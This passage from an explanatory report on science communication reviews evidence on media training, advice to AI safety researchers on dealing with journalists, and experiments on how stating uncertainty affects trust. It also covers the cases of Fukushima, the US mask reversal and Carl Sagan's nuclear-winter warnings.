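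The study seriously weakens the case for one-day workshops, but it has limits. The researchers could not assign students to the course at random, and 29 pairs are too few to detect a very small benefit. Audience members also disagreed widely about what good communication was, with scores for the same video on a single question ranging from 2 to 7. The test was a short talk to a camera on an uncontroversial subject. Nobody interrupted the students, asked a hostile question or cut their answers, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether training helps in a difficult interview.

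In *What Did They Learn?* (2022), Capers, Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues returned to the same videos to see what had changed. The trainees used less jargon after the course, but they told no more stories and their language was no simpler. Speakers who hesitated or moved their hands a lot tended to get lower ratings for clarity and credibility, while smiling was associated with improved scores. The trainees had known all semester which question they would have to answer at the end, and the researchers were "astonished at the lack of strategic preparation", in a passage quoted by the research-summary site SciCommBites.

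### Why trainees report more benefit than audiences do

Other evaluations are more encouraging. Clarkson, Houghton and colleagues, in *Speaking about science* (2018), assessed a programme that graduate students at the University of Washington run for each other. Trainees and outside reviewers both judged that the trainees used good communication techniques more after the course than before. But the Connecticut controls also improved, without any training, perhaps because they were doing the task for the second time. A before-and-after comparison can't separate that kind of improvement from the effect of a course.

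*A new approach for increasing graduate students' science communication capacity and confidence* (Harrington, McWilliams and colleagues, 2024) followed 12 graduate students through two years of writing courses, an internship and work as writing tutors. The students said they had become more confident and less apprehensive about writing. Assessors also scored their written work higher on average than that of students outside the programme. However, the group was small and self-selected, and writing several drafts of an article is very different from answering a reporter who has a deadline in an hour.

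These results can all be true because they measure different things. A course can raise researchers' confidence by making an unfamiliar situation familiar. Outside reviewers who look for particular techniques may find more of them, while ordinary viewers, who each have their own idea of a good speaker, notice no difference. Confidence may still be worth having, because a researcher who feels ready is more likely to return a reporter's call. If she doesn't, the reporter may call someone who knows less. But a confident researcher may also accept interviews on subjects she doesn't know well.

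Training may work better when the task is narrow, because a broad task such as explaining how science works gives trainees a much less specific goal. Walter, Wathelet and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Media Training Session Is Effective in Reinforcing Psychiatrists' Communication Skills*, evaluated a brief session on talking to journalists about suicide. Some coverage of suicide can lead to further deaths and other coverage can help prevent them, so the World Health Organization publishes recommendations for reporting on it. The session made the psychiatrists better at helping journalists follow those recommendations.

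### What people advise AI researchers to do

Advisers disagree about whether AI safety researchers should talk to journalists at all. *How to Talk to Journalists*, a 2025 guide by a reporter, says they should, and that media training contains very little secret knowledge. It sums up its advice as picking up the phone and agreeing the terms before sharing anything. It adds that if a source lets slip an unrelated detail, it will probably never appear, because reporters are busy and most such details aren't news.

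Others are much warier. The guide quotes Nathan Young, who deals with journalists "like a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers". JKM asked how to handle a reporter's message on the online forum of the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to AI safety. One person replied that "Rule 1 is don't talk to reporters", but made an exception for reporters the researcher already knows who have been accurate and fair on subjects she understands well. The same person sometimes offers to explain things off the record, and says only one reporter has ever accepted.

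The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups, advises people not to give interviews at parties or answer a journalist's message hastily. It recommends replying promptly with questions about the project, then deciding whether to take part. During one turbulent period, it told group organisers to decline interviews politely for a few weeks, partly because it had no capacity to train them.

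Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, says in *talking to journalists* that she talks to them as much as possible, in a relaxed way and without much of an agenda. She has spoken to perhaps hundreds and can think of about two cases where the coverage felt unfair. She doesn't know whether her approach is safe for other people. She suggests that she may expect less of a news story than others do or mind the risk less, or that journalists may respond to how a source treats them.

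All of this advice rests on personal experience, which is skewed. Someone who avoids reporters rarely meets the good ones, and someone who has had hundreds of pleasant conversations with them may be easy to like. The disagreement also depends partly on what a researcher has to protect. Grace admits that she might act differently if she had more to hide. An academic discussing a published survey can be open, while an employee of an AI company who knows about an unreleased model has good reason to be careful. It makes sense for both to check a reporter's earlier articles, which takes ten minutes.

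Advice on what to say is less divided, though the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* warns that nobody wants to hear a script, which conflicts somewhat with using prepared key points. The guide, which covers conversations in general, recommends personal stories, real incidents and open admission of uncertainty. It also suggests replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes". "Human extinction" is easier to understand, but "existential risk" usually also covers a permanent loss of human control, so speakers who worry mainly about that should say so.

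### What preparation can be relied on to do

The best-supported effects of training are greater confidence among researchers and, in the Connecticut trainees, less jargon. It is plausible but not established that audiences will trust researchers more as a result. Rogers and Norton showed that listeners prefer fluent answers, and rehearsal should make answers more fluent, but their experiments didn't include rehearsal.

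Experience may matter more than instruction. Vagni, Tartarisco and colleagues (2025), in *Psychophysiological correlates of science communicators*, recorded the heartbeats of 32 Italian researchers during live television interviews and asked 26 students to rate their performance. Researchers rated low for clarity and authority showed a clear pattern of stress during the interview and recovery after it, while the others stayed steadier. Staying calm may help people speak well, or people may stay calm because they know they speak well. All 32 had at least five years' experience of public communication, so the study can't show how they acquired their skill.

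Rubega and colleagues suspect that their trainees hadn't practised enough, since each had only two chances in fifteen weeks to plan, give and review an interview. If they are right, a researcher would gain more from a dozen small interviews with local newspapers and radio stations than from another workshop, but they did not test this.

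## How stating uncertainty affects trust

The engineer from the dam example has to decide how much doubt to express in her answers. Her range of 5% to 20% reflects technical uncertainty, which is what remains unknown after a measurement, model or forecast. The other team's lower estimate shows expert disagreement, meaning qualified people have reached different conclusions.

Researchers often worry that admitting ignorance will make them look incompetent. But Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some experts think scientists and decision-makers too often hid uncertainty about COVID-19, and that the public trusted them less when the evidence changed. Experiments suggest that stating uncertainty as a range does little harm to trust, while vague hedging does slightly more. Disagreement among experts often makes people less sure of a claim, but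 it less often makes them distrust the person making it.

### One estimate in four wordings

The engineer could give a reporter her estimate in any of these ways.

| Form | What she says | What a listener may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Point | "The dam has a 12% chance of failing within thirty years unless the owner repairs it." | She has measured the risk exactly |
| Range | "The chance is about 12%, and it could be anywhere from 5% to 20%." | She knows roughly how far out she could be |
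| Verbal hedge | "The dam might fail within thirty years, but there's some uncertainty about that." | The danger could be tiny or enormous |
| Range with its reason | "It's about 12%, and could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, because nobody has been able to inspect the back of the main gate." | There is one particular gap, and an inspection could close it |

The last column is guesswork, but researchers have tested the first three forms repeatedly.

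### Ranges and vague hedges

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) reported five experiments with a total of 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a central figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), while another read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

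| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Central figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague hedge | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Stating the uncertainty as a numerical range made no reliable difference to trust ratings for the number or its writers. Saying that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" lowered the number's rating by a full point and the writers' rating by about a third of a point. This is likely because readers given the range could see that the figure might be about 5% out in either direction, while the others had to guess the size of the error.

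Giving a range had almost no effect on trust in the source, which is what researchers fear losing. Across the four online experiments, that trust fell by 0.03 standard deviations with a range and by 0.21, a small drop, with a hedge. Trust in the number itself fell by 0.15 and 0.55 respectively, which is reasonable, since people should rely on a figure less once they learn that it is imprecise.

In the later experiments, readers barely noticed when the team halved or doubled the width of the range, so a speaker probably has to say whether a range is wide. In another test, the article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Even a range this wide did not reliably reduce trust in the number when the article also gave the central figure, but giving the range alone lowered trust by about half a point. The word "estimated" did not lower trust, apparently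 because readers didn't see it as a warning. The engineer should therefore give her middle figure and her range together, and say that the range is wide.

The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, while others read that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much. This was a favourable test, because the readers had volunteered for the survey and already thought well of the statisticians. Stating uncertainty did not increase trust in any of the five experiments.

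Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, repeated the test during the pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries. According to Scimex's summary, *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, giving numerical uncertainty made the information seem slightly less trustworthy but did not change trust in its source, whereas saying only that a number could be higher or lower reduced trust in the source. The two teams overlap, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but the new sample was large and much more international.

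Evidence is mixed on whether giving a reason for uncertainty increases trust. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, describe an experiment with 750 people in which scientists earned more trust when they explained the limitations of an estimate of earthquake risk. But *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that people trusted information less when its source described the quality of the underlying evidence as low or uncertain, and that giving a reason did not help. A reason may still be useful to reporters because they can check it.

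### Forecasts with and without limits

Researchers who study a danger usually have to talk about the future, whereas unemployment figures describe the past. In the main experiment on uncertainty about the future, *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) presented predictions of sea level rise to a representative sample of 1,174 Americans. Some read only the most likely rise, some also read a worst case, and some read both a best and a worst case.

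In one experiment, giving both the best and worst cases increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message. The gain was modest, at 4.9 percentage points on one of the measures, and held regardless of education or political party. Giving only the worst case did not produce this gain. People may suspect that a scientist who mentions only the worst case is trying to frighten them, but the experiment did not establish why the results differed.

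Stanford News (2019) reports that half of the respondents also read a warning that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This warning eliminated the benefit of giving the range. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe suggests that scientists weigh the pros and cons of different ways of disclosing uncertainty.

This could easily become an excuse for leaving out the most serious unknown. If the engineer knows that an earthquake could invalidate her calculation, a range that ignores earthquakes is misleading. The loss of trust from mentioning them also looks tolerable. In Howe's experiment, the extra sentence brought trust back to roughly what it would have been with a single estimate, and not reliably lower.

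### Why disagreement among experts is harder to handle

Gustafson and Rice collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted them by the type of uncertainty involved. Most harmful effects came from experiments that showed experts or evidence in conflict. Ranges and probabilities generally had positive effects or none. They also report that ranges never did harm and disagreement never helped, but their table contains an exception to each. In research on chemical hazards, ranges made a source seem more trustworthy but less expert. In a study of electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's rating of the state of scientific knowledge.

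Seventeen of the papers in the table recorded a negative effect of disagreement, but only four recorded a fall in the credibility of the message or its source. The most common result, in ten papers, was that people thought scientists were less certain. That conclusion is correct when scientists disagree, but it becomes a problem when false balance in the news exaggerates the disagreement.

One plausible explanation for the difference is that a speaker who gives a range shows that she knows the limits of her knowledge, whereas listeners who hear two experts contradict each other, and can't check either calculation, have no good way to choose between them. Some may settle on a figure in between, and others may decide that nobody knows. Gustafson and Rice add that people seem to prefer ambiguity to conflict, and that a dissenting expert is direct evidence against the claim, while a margin of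 error isn't. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that the precision of a range stops people from taking it as a sign of incompetence, though they did not set out to test this.

A newer synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), combined 71 studies with 62,895 participants and found a much weaker contrast. Neither technical uncertainty nor expert disagreement reliably reduced credibility. Both made attitudes to the message slightly less favourable, by 0.15 and 0.12 standard deviations respectively, although the first figure rests on only three results. The team counted phrases such as "somewhat higher or lower" as technical uncertainty, so that category includes hedges, which do some harm, as well as ranges, which mostly don't. Acknowledging that something is not yet known raised credibility by 0.09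 standard deviations, a tiny gain where most researchers fear a loss.

The engineer can't honestly leave out the other team, and a competent reporter would find it anyway. She can help readers judge the disagreement by explaining its source, for instance that the other team assumes the owner will keep the water level low, and by saying how many specialists hold each view. In one experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, people who already trusted scientists became more supportive of an environmental policy as the reported share of experts in agreement rose. People who distrusted scientists became less supportive, possibly because they took near-unanimity as a sign of collusion.

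### Sceptics and believers react in opposite directions

Average effects near zero can hide large differences between people. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that they were not. Half of the messages also described the evidence as uncertain. A second study used the same design with 1,001 people and evidence about hurricanes.

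When the messages expressed no doubt, people trusted the ones that matched their existing beliefs and distrusted the ones that didn't. This gap narrowed when the messages admitted uncertainty, and it almost disappeared in the hurricane study. People who disagreed with a finding trusted it and its source more, while people who agreed with it trusted them less. A researcher can therefore gain trust from a sceptical audience by admitting uncertainty, but may slightly disappoint a supportive one.

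Van der Bles and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in attitudes to immigration and found none. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in that earlier study may not have been controversial enough to produce one. A person's attitude to uncertainty may also matter. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) tested journalism about brain imaging in *Too sure or not sure enough?* and concluded that trust may depend on whether scientists express as much uncertainty as a knowledgeable audience can tolerate.

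### What openness cost in the pandemic

Public health officials usually want people both to trust them and to act, and these aims can conflict. Petersen, Bor and colleagues compared open and vague descriptions of a vaccine in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). The study had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it reduced trust.

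This experiment tested openness about bad news, which is slightly different from openness about uncertainty, since a listener may learn for certain that a vaccine works less well than she hoped. Uncertainty about a treatment can also put people off. *Navigating doubt* (2026) found that it made a new medicine seem less effective and less acceptable. A speaker who measures success only by how many people follow the advice will therefore see candour as a drawback.

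In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) report five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on how people react to uncertain findings about COVID-19. Emphasising the uncertainty in projections reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down increased support for science-based policies in the short term, but later reversals in the projections could weaken that benefit or even lower trust in science.

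Two other experiments measured the same participants' trust before and after a claim about a vaccine was overturned. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024) showed 800 people a fictitious statement from a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the finding was overturned, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar experiment by Batteux and colleagues, in which admitting doubt about a vaccine's effectiveness did not necessarily reduce trust at first. When the vaccine turned out to work less well than promised, trust in the government's representative fell less among participants who had received the more cautious message.

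The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that important information was missing, including about uncertainty and harms. But people are not always good judges of why they hold a view. The survey also covered only hesitant people, so it can't show how the communication affected everyone else.

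A cautious researcher may keep her audience's trust but still lose most of the audience to someone less cautious, because caution can also reduce the number of people who see a message. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used software to score how certain over two million Twitter posts about research sounded, and found that users shared the more uncertain posts less often. Certain and uncertain posts might have dealt with different subjects, so the team also ran an experiment with AI-written posts expressing high or low uncertainty, and found the same pattern.

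### The nuclear industry's briefings in 2011

During the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade association of American nuclear utilities, had to brief reporters when much of what they wanted to know was unavailable. It opened every briefing with "This is what we know right now, but it may change", and promised to tell them if it did. It then told reporters where there was too little information and supplied experts who could discuss those points. The Japanese government's spokesman, by contrast, had announced on the first evening that there would be no radiation leak.

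This account comes from *Speculation Substituted for Fact*, an article on the website of JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. Its author, Paul Dickman, directed the American Nuclear Society's study of the accident. He considers the briefings among the best communication of the crisis and believes they limited misinformation. But he is a nuclear specialist praising a nuclear trade body, and he gives no figures on trust. The institute also wanted to reassure officials about American reactors, and it aimed its programme at journalists and decision-makers rather than the general public.

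The opening sentence is still worth copying. It takes a few seconds to say, it doesn't require a number, and the experiments on reversals suggest that it would help if the facts changed. Unlike a vague hedge, it separates what the speaker knows from what she doesn't and commits her to an update. Nobody appears to have compared the two in an experiment.

### What nobody has tested

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete synthesis of the evidence on speakers. It combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, even among the seven studies without major design flaws. Individually, 23 of the 28 found no effect. But Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* notes that 27 of the studies used fictitious texts and 15 named no author. These studies therefore reveal little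 about a known researcher who admits doubt while a critic on the same programme claims to be sure. Researchers also disagree on how to measure uncertainty. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 different measures in 58 studies.

The largest gap in the research concerns deep uncertainty, where nobody knows which model is right and even the probability is a matter of judgement. Dangers that have never occurred usually involve this kind of uncertainty. No one has observed the smoke from a hundred burning cities, so nobody can check a forecast of nuclear winter against past cases. The closest experiments dealt with storm surges and earthquakes, which, unlike nuclear winter, happen regularly and leave records. Admitting the limits of knowledge cancelled a gain in trust in one experiment and increased trust in the other.

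In its *Paper Summary* of experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, AI Impacts concludes that it is fine to express uncertainty to the public numerically. That is fair for unemployment figures, but we cannot infer from those experiments how people would react to a researcher giving a probability of an AI catastrophe.

Technical uncertainty and expert disagreement may also be hard to tell apart for such events. Suppose one specialist puts the chance of an unprecedented disaster at 1% and another puts it at 50%. A speaker could report this as "between 1% and 50%", which sounds like a margin of error, although no measurement produced it and the two specialists may disagree about almost everything. Listeners might take the range as a sign of honesty or decide that the experts have no idea. None of these experiments can show which reaction is more likely.

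## What happens when events contradict the expert

A researcher who speaks about a danger can be wrong by telling people they are safe when they aren't, or by warning of a disaster that never comes. If the engineer from the dam example says on television that families downstream can stay, and the dam bursts a week later, everyone will know she was wrong. If she instead gives it a one in eight chance of failing within thirty years, and it doesn't fail, her estimate may have been good, but people may still remember her for raising a false alarm.

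Four well-known cases do not establish whether false reassurance reduces trust in a speaker more than false alarm does. The belief that it does is common and plausible, and the clearest fall in trust among the four followed reassurance, in Japan in 2011. But the polls on the alarming forecasts are too poor for a comparison, and only one of those forecasts plainly failed.

### Television experts after Fukushima

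The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, and most of Japan followed the accident on television. According to The Japan Times, the government, plant operator Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) and the scientists in the studios kept stressing that the radiation posed no immediate threat to health. A few weeks later, viewers learned that contamination had been spreading through Fukushima prefecture and into the region around Tokyo, and those who might be at risk lost confidence in television news.

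"No immediate threat" was a poor choice of words even where it was accurate. Low doses of radiation don't make people ill within days. Any harm they do comes from slightly raising the chance of cancer years later, and parents were worried about that risk when they were deciding whether a child could play outside.

The experts had little information. Martin Fackler, then the New York Times's Tokyo bureau chief, recalls in Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Communication in the Fukushima Crisis* that the government and TEPCO told reporters nothing for ten days. He had to call scientists overseas to learn that the explosions at the plant probably meant partial meltdowns. But Geoff Brumfiel, who covered the accident from London for the journal Nature, thought plenty of figures were available from the start, though nobody explained them.

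Foreign reporters used the word "meltdown" within hours of the first explosion, while Japan's national newspapers and public broadcaster, NHK, avoided it for months, according to *Media Coverage of Fukushima, Ten Years Later*. An inquiry later found that TEPCO's president had told staff not to use the word, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-utility chief blamed for delayed mention of ‘meltdown’ in Fukushima incident*. DW reported that the government and the company admitted about two months after the accident that three reactor cores had melted. Naoto Sekimura, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tokyo, told an American scientific panel that fuel had begun melting five hours after the earthquake (summarized in SEJ's *Japanese Scientist*).

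Viewers also saw an unrepresentative selection of experts. A reporter for a Japanese news agency, writing for the Reuters Institute (2017), described interviewing specialists who thought the radiation might harm people's health. The news editor rejected the article because it might cause a panic. According to Tateno and Yokoyama (2013), in *Public anxiety, trust, and the role of mediators in communicating risk*, the Meteorological Society of Japan stopped its members from publishing their own fallout forecasts. A government computer system began forecasting the fallout almost immediately, but the government released none of the forecasts for nearly two weeks. Meanwhile, the residents of at least one community evacuated into the fallout's path.

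Some of the scientists who could have warned people kept quiet, and editors left others out of their coverage. When events contradicted the reassurance, it probably damaged the reputation of Japanese scientists in general, including those who had never reassured anyone.

Toshio Katsukawa, a fisheries scientist, taught himself about radiation because he was worried about what to feed his children. He then explained it online and became so popular that he ended up on television. He pointed out that most of the radioactive iodine escaped in the first two days, so "there was no time to wait for uncertainty to disappear". He found that most people didn't demand perfect information and accepted uncertainty if someone explained it carefully. This is one man's experience with an audience that had sought him out, but it fits the experiments on ranges and hedges.

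### Shunichi Yamashita and the village of Iitate

Shunichi Yamashita was highly qualified to talk about radiation, having studied survivors of the Nagasaki bomb and visited Chernobyl nearly a hundred times. Fukushima prefecture invited him to explain the risks to residents, and at the first meeting, on 20 March 2011, he told them that "the effects of radiation do not come to people who are happy and laughing".

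In *Studying the Fukushima Aftermath*, an August 2011 interview with Der Spiegel, Yamashita explained that the audience's gloom had shocked him. He had wanted people to relax because experiments on rats suggested that animals prone to stress suffer more from radiation. But his listeners had contaminated homes, and his remark could easily sound as if anyone who fell ill would have their own mood to blame.

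Yamashita's other controversial statement concerned a dose of 100 millisieverts (a measure of radiation's biological effect). The interviewer suggested he had said 100 millisieverts a year would be fine. Yamashita replied that he had said only that nobody could prove a higher risk of cancer below that level.

Both the reassuring and the worrying view of low doses can be defended. The interviewer quoted an estimate that if 100 people each receive 100 millisieverts, one will get cancer as a result. Radiation protection specialists usually assume that risk is proportional to dose, in which case 10 millisieverts would cause one extra cancer among 1,000 people. Several hundred of those people will get cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra case. "We cannot prove a higher risk" is therefore true, and "there is probably a small risk" may be too, but a frightened parent is likely to hear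 the first as "it's safe". Many Japanese had also heard for years that no dose was entirely free of risk, and *Discussion on the boundary of risk assessment and risk management* attributes part of the later mistrust to the sudden appearance of a figure that sounded like a safe limit.

Events contradicted expert reassurance most severely in Iitate, a farming village of about 6,100 people some 40 kilometres from the plant. *Contamination and community support in the aftermath of the Fukushima disaster* (Itonaga, 2014) reports that rain and snow brought radioactive material down on the village on 15 March. A meter outside the village office showed 44.7 microsieverts an hour, roughly a chest X-ray every one to two hours. Itonaga, an academic who had worked with the village for about twenty years, urged the mayor to evacuate children and pregnant women quickly. Some villagers left, but they returned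 by the end of March after experts led by Yamashita, whom the village had commissioned, advised that it was safe.

On 28 and 29 March, another team measured radiation of 30 microsieverts an hour in the south of the village. The mayor refused to publish the results, so the team published them. On 22 April the government designated the whole village for evacuation, and three years later people were still not allowed to live there.

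Itonaga had argued for evacuation and worked with a researcher from an anti-nuclear group, so he is not neutral. Yet the doses he reports are far below 100 millisieverts. Villagers' average external exposure over the first four months was 3.6 millisieverts by one estimate from official data and 7 by his colleagues' estimate. In its 2020 report, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation found no documented health effects among Fukushima residents that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident. Yamashita's forecast that the population would suffer no direct effects may turn out correct.

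The government contradicted Yamashita in Iitate by ordering the villagers to leave. It had chosen a limit of 20 millisieverts a year, the strictest end of the range that international guidance suggested for an emergency. Yamashita told Der Spiegel that choosing a limit is a political decision in which officials weigh the risk from radiation against the risks of moving people. By that reasoning, his team had answered a question that no radiation specialist could settle, because whether Iitate was "safe" depended on how much risk the villagers were willing to accept.

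Villagers had acted on such assurances. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Fukushima and Hiroshima* describes a Mr Sato, who trusted the government's announcements and let his four grandchildren play outside. When he learned about the contamination, he was full of regret.

Mariko Nishizawa interviewed Iitate residents in 2011 and 2012 about how they came to distrust experts. Nishizawa (2025) reports in *Studies on the Role of Experts in Conveying Safety Information* that experts who focused on accurate safety information did not gain enough credibility with people worried about their past exposure. She recommends that training for scientists who work in disaster areas include empathy and care. In terms of the three parts of credibility, these experts offered more evidence of their competence to people who doubted their goodwill. Yamashita had noticed this himself by August, when he said of his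 standing in Fukushima that "it doesn't even help that I am the expert from Nagasaki and Chernobyl".

By then he had changed his approach "from black-and-white to gray scale". When people asked whether doses below 100 millisieverts were completely safe, he said he didn't know. Nobody measured whether this helped. *Current State and Problems of Radiation Risk Communication* (Kuroda, 2017) reports that when the village surveyed its scattered households in May 2012, 72.2% of the 1,755 respondents chose the statement that there were numerous opinions on radiation and they did not know which one was true. Only 4.4% said they already knew enough.

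### How far trust fell in Japan

This is the best-measured of the four cases because Japan's science ministry (MEXT) was already running a regular internet poll before the accident. *Toward a Robust and Resilient Society*, the ministry's 2013 white paper, gives the share of respondents who found scientists' statements trustworthy or rather trustworthy.

| Date of poll | Found scientists' statements trustworthy |
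|---|---|
| May–June 2010 | 75.9% |
| October–November 2010 | 84.5% |
| April 2011 (different question) | 40.6% |
| May–June 2011 | 66.3% |
| October–November 2011 | 64.2% |
| January–February 2012 | 66.5% |

In polls that asked the same question, trust fell by 18 points between late 2010 and mid-2011 and then stayed level. Measured from the earlier 2010 poll, the drop was only about 10 points. The share who answered with an unqualified "yes" fell more steeply, from 15.9% to 5.8%. The larger fall, from 84.5% to 40.6%, relies on the April poll, which asked people whether they agreed with a statement and offered different answers. The ministry warns against comparing that poll with the others.

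Experts seem to have underestimated the change in public trust. In July 2011, the ministry's research institute asked 946 experts whether the public trusted scientists and engineers. About 44% thought so and 39% did not.

Trust in other Japanese institutions fell too. *Tracing Individual Perceptions of Media Credibility in Post-3.11 Japan* (2020) reproduces figures from the public relations firm Edelman in which trust in government fell from 51% in 2011 to 24% in 2012, and trust in the media from 48% to 33%. But only 36% had trusted the media in 2010, so 48% was an unusually high starting point.

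These polls cannot show how much of the damage came from experts' reassurances. Scientists had also failed to foresee an earthquake of that size, and engineers had built a plant that the tsunami overwhelmed. The government had withheld the fallout forecasts and raised the radiation limit for schoolchildren from 1 to 20 millisieverts a year without explaining why. Tateno and Yokoyama surveyed parents in four regions and traced their anxiety to distrust of the government and uncertainty about the science, rather than to ignorance of it. More lectures on how radiation works were therefore unlikely to calm them.

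### The American reversal on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in preventing the general public from catching the coronavirus, and that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that "there's no reason to be walking around with a mask". On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that everyone wear a cloth face covering in public places where it was hard to stay apart.

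The scientific case had changed somewhat in those five weeks. Earlier trials of masks against flu had found little clear benefit to the wearer outside hospitals, and officials had assumed that most people who spread the virus would have symptoms and could stay at home. In late March, Kimball and colleagues (2020) reported on a nursing home near Seattle where 13 of the 23 residents who tested positive had no symptoms on the day of the test. If people who felt well could spread the virus, masks might be worth wearing to protect others. But reports that people without symptoms could infect others had been appearing since January, so officials could have presented the question as open much earlier.

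Worries about supply also shaped the message. Adams mentioned them in the same tweet, and Fauci told the financial news site TheStreet in June that health officials had been concerned about a severe shortage of masks for medical staff. Critics concluded that officials had told a well-meant lie, but Fauci's private correspondence suggests otherwise. On 5 February he advised a former health secretary by email that masks were really for infected people, and that the typical drugstore mask would not keep the virus out. He had no reason to mislead one traveller to protect the national supply, so he probably believed what he wrote. Most likely, officials did doubt the benefit of masks, and the shortage led them to state that doubt as fact.

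People reasonably asked why health workers needed masks that did not work. The answer was that hospital staff use tightly fitting respirators and spend hours close to infected patients, but the slogan left this out. "We don't know whether a mask will protect you, and nurses need them more" would have been just as short, and April's advice would not have contradicted it.

Any immediate loss of trust was too small to show up in polls. In late April 2020, three weeks after the reversal on masks, Pew found confidence in scientists one point higher than in January 2019. Trust fell later that year. In polls by KFF, an American health policy organisation, the share who trusted the CDC to provide reliable information about the virus fell from 83% in April to 67% in September, and the share who trusted Fauci to do so fell from 78% to 68%. By then President Trump had repeatedly criticised Fauci, and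 mask-wearing had become a sign of party loyalty. The reversal's main harm may have been that it gave critics something to quote for years, but no poll separates its effect from that of other events that summer.

The size of the February error is also still unclear. In a trial across hundreds of Bangladeshi villages, Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that promoting surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about a tenth, while the result for cloth masks was inconclusive. Calling masks "not effective" was too strong, but the benefit was modest.

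### Carl Sagan, nuclear winter and the Kuwaiti oil fires

The astronomer Carl Sagan was the most famous scientist in America when he began warning about nuclear winter. He described it on 30 October 1983 in Parade, a magazine that millions of Americans received with their Sunday newspaper. A public conference in Washington followed the next day. The research paper, by Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues, did not appear in Science until December, although the team had shown the work to about a hundred scientists that spring.

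The paper estimated that smoke and dust from a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. Its simple model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or real oceans. The paper acknowledged that oceans would soften the cooling. Sagan went further in public, arguing that there might be a threshold of perhaps 500 to 2,000 warheads beyond which a war could set off a climatic catastrophe.

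Better models soon gave milder results. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who later defended Hansen, wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They still expected enough cooling to threaten harvests far from the fighting. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) later used a modern climate model and again found catastrophic effects, but Reisner and colleagues (2018), working at Los Alamos, calculated that a regional war would send much less soot into the upper atmosphere. Nobody can check these results against an actual war, so critics who call nuclear winter a failed prediction are claiming too much.

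The oil fires in Kuwait were a partial test of Sagan's predictions about smoke and climate. In January 1991, as war with Iraq began, Sagan warned on the ABC programme Nightline that smoke from burning oil wells could rise into the upper atmosphere and disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He compared the possible result to 1816, the "year without a summer" that followed the eruption of Tambora. Another guest, the physicist Fred Singer, said the smoke would stay low and rain would wash it out within days.

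Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells, and the last of them burned until November. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke (1992), who flew a research aircraft through the smoke, found that it absorbed 75% to 80% of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf. But they judged the global effects insignificant because the fires produced fewer particles than expected, and the smoke was less black than expected, did not rise very high, and did not stay in the air for long. Summer in South Asia was normal.

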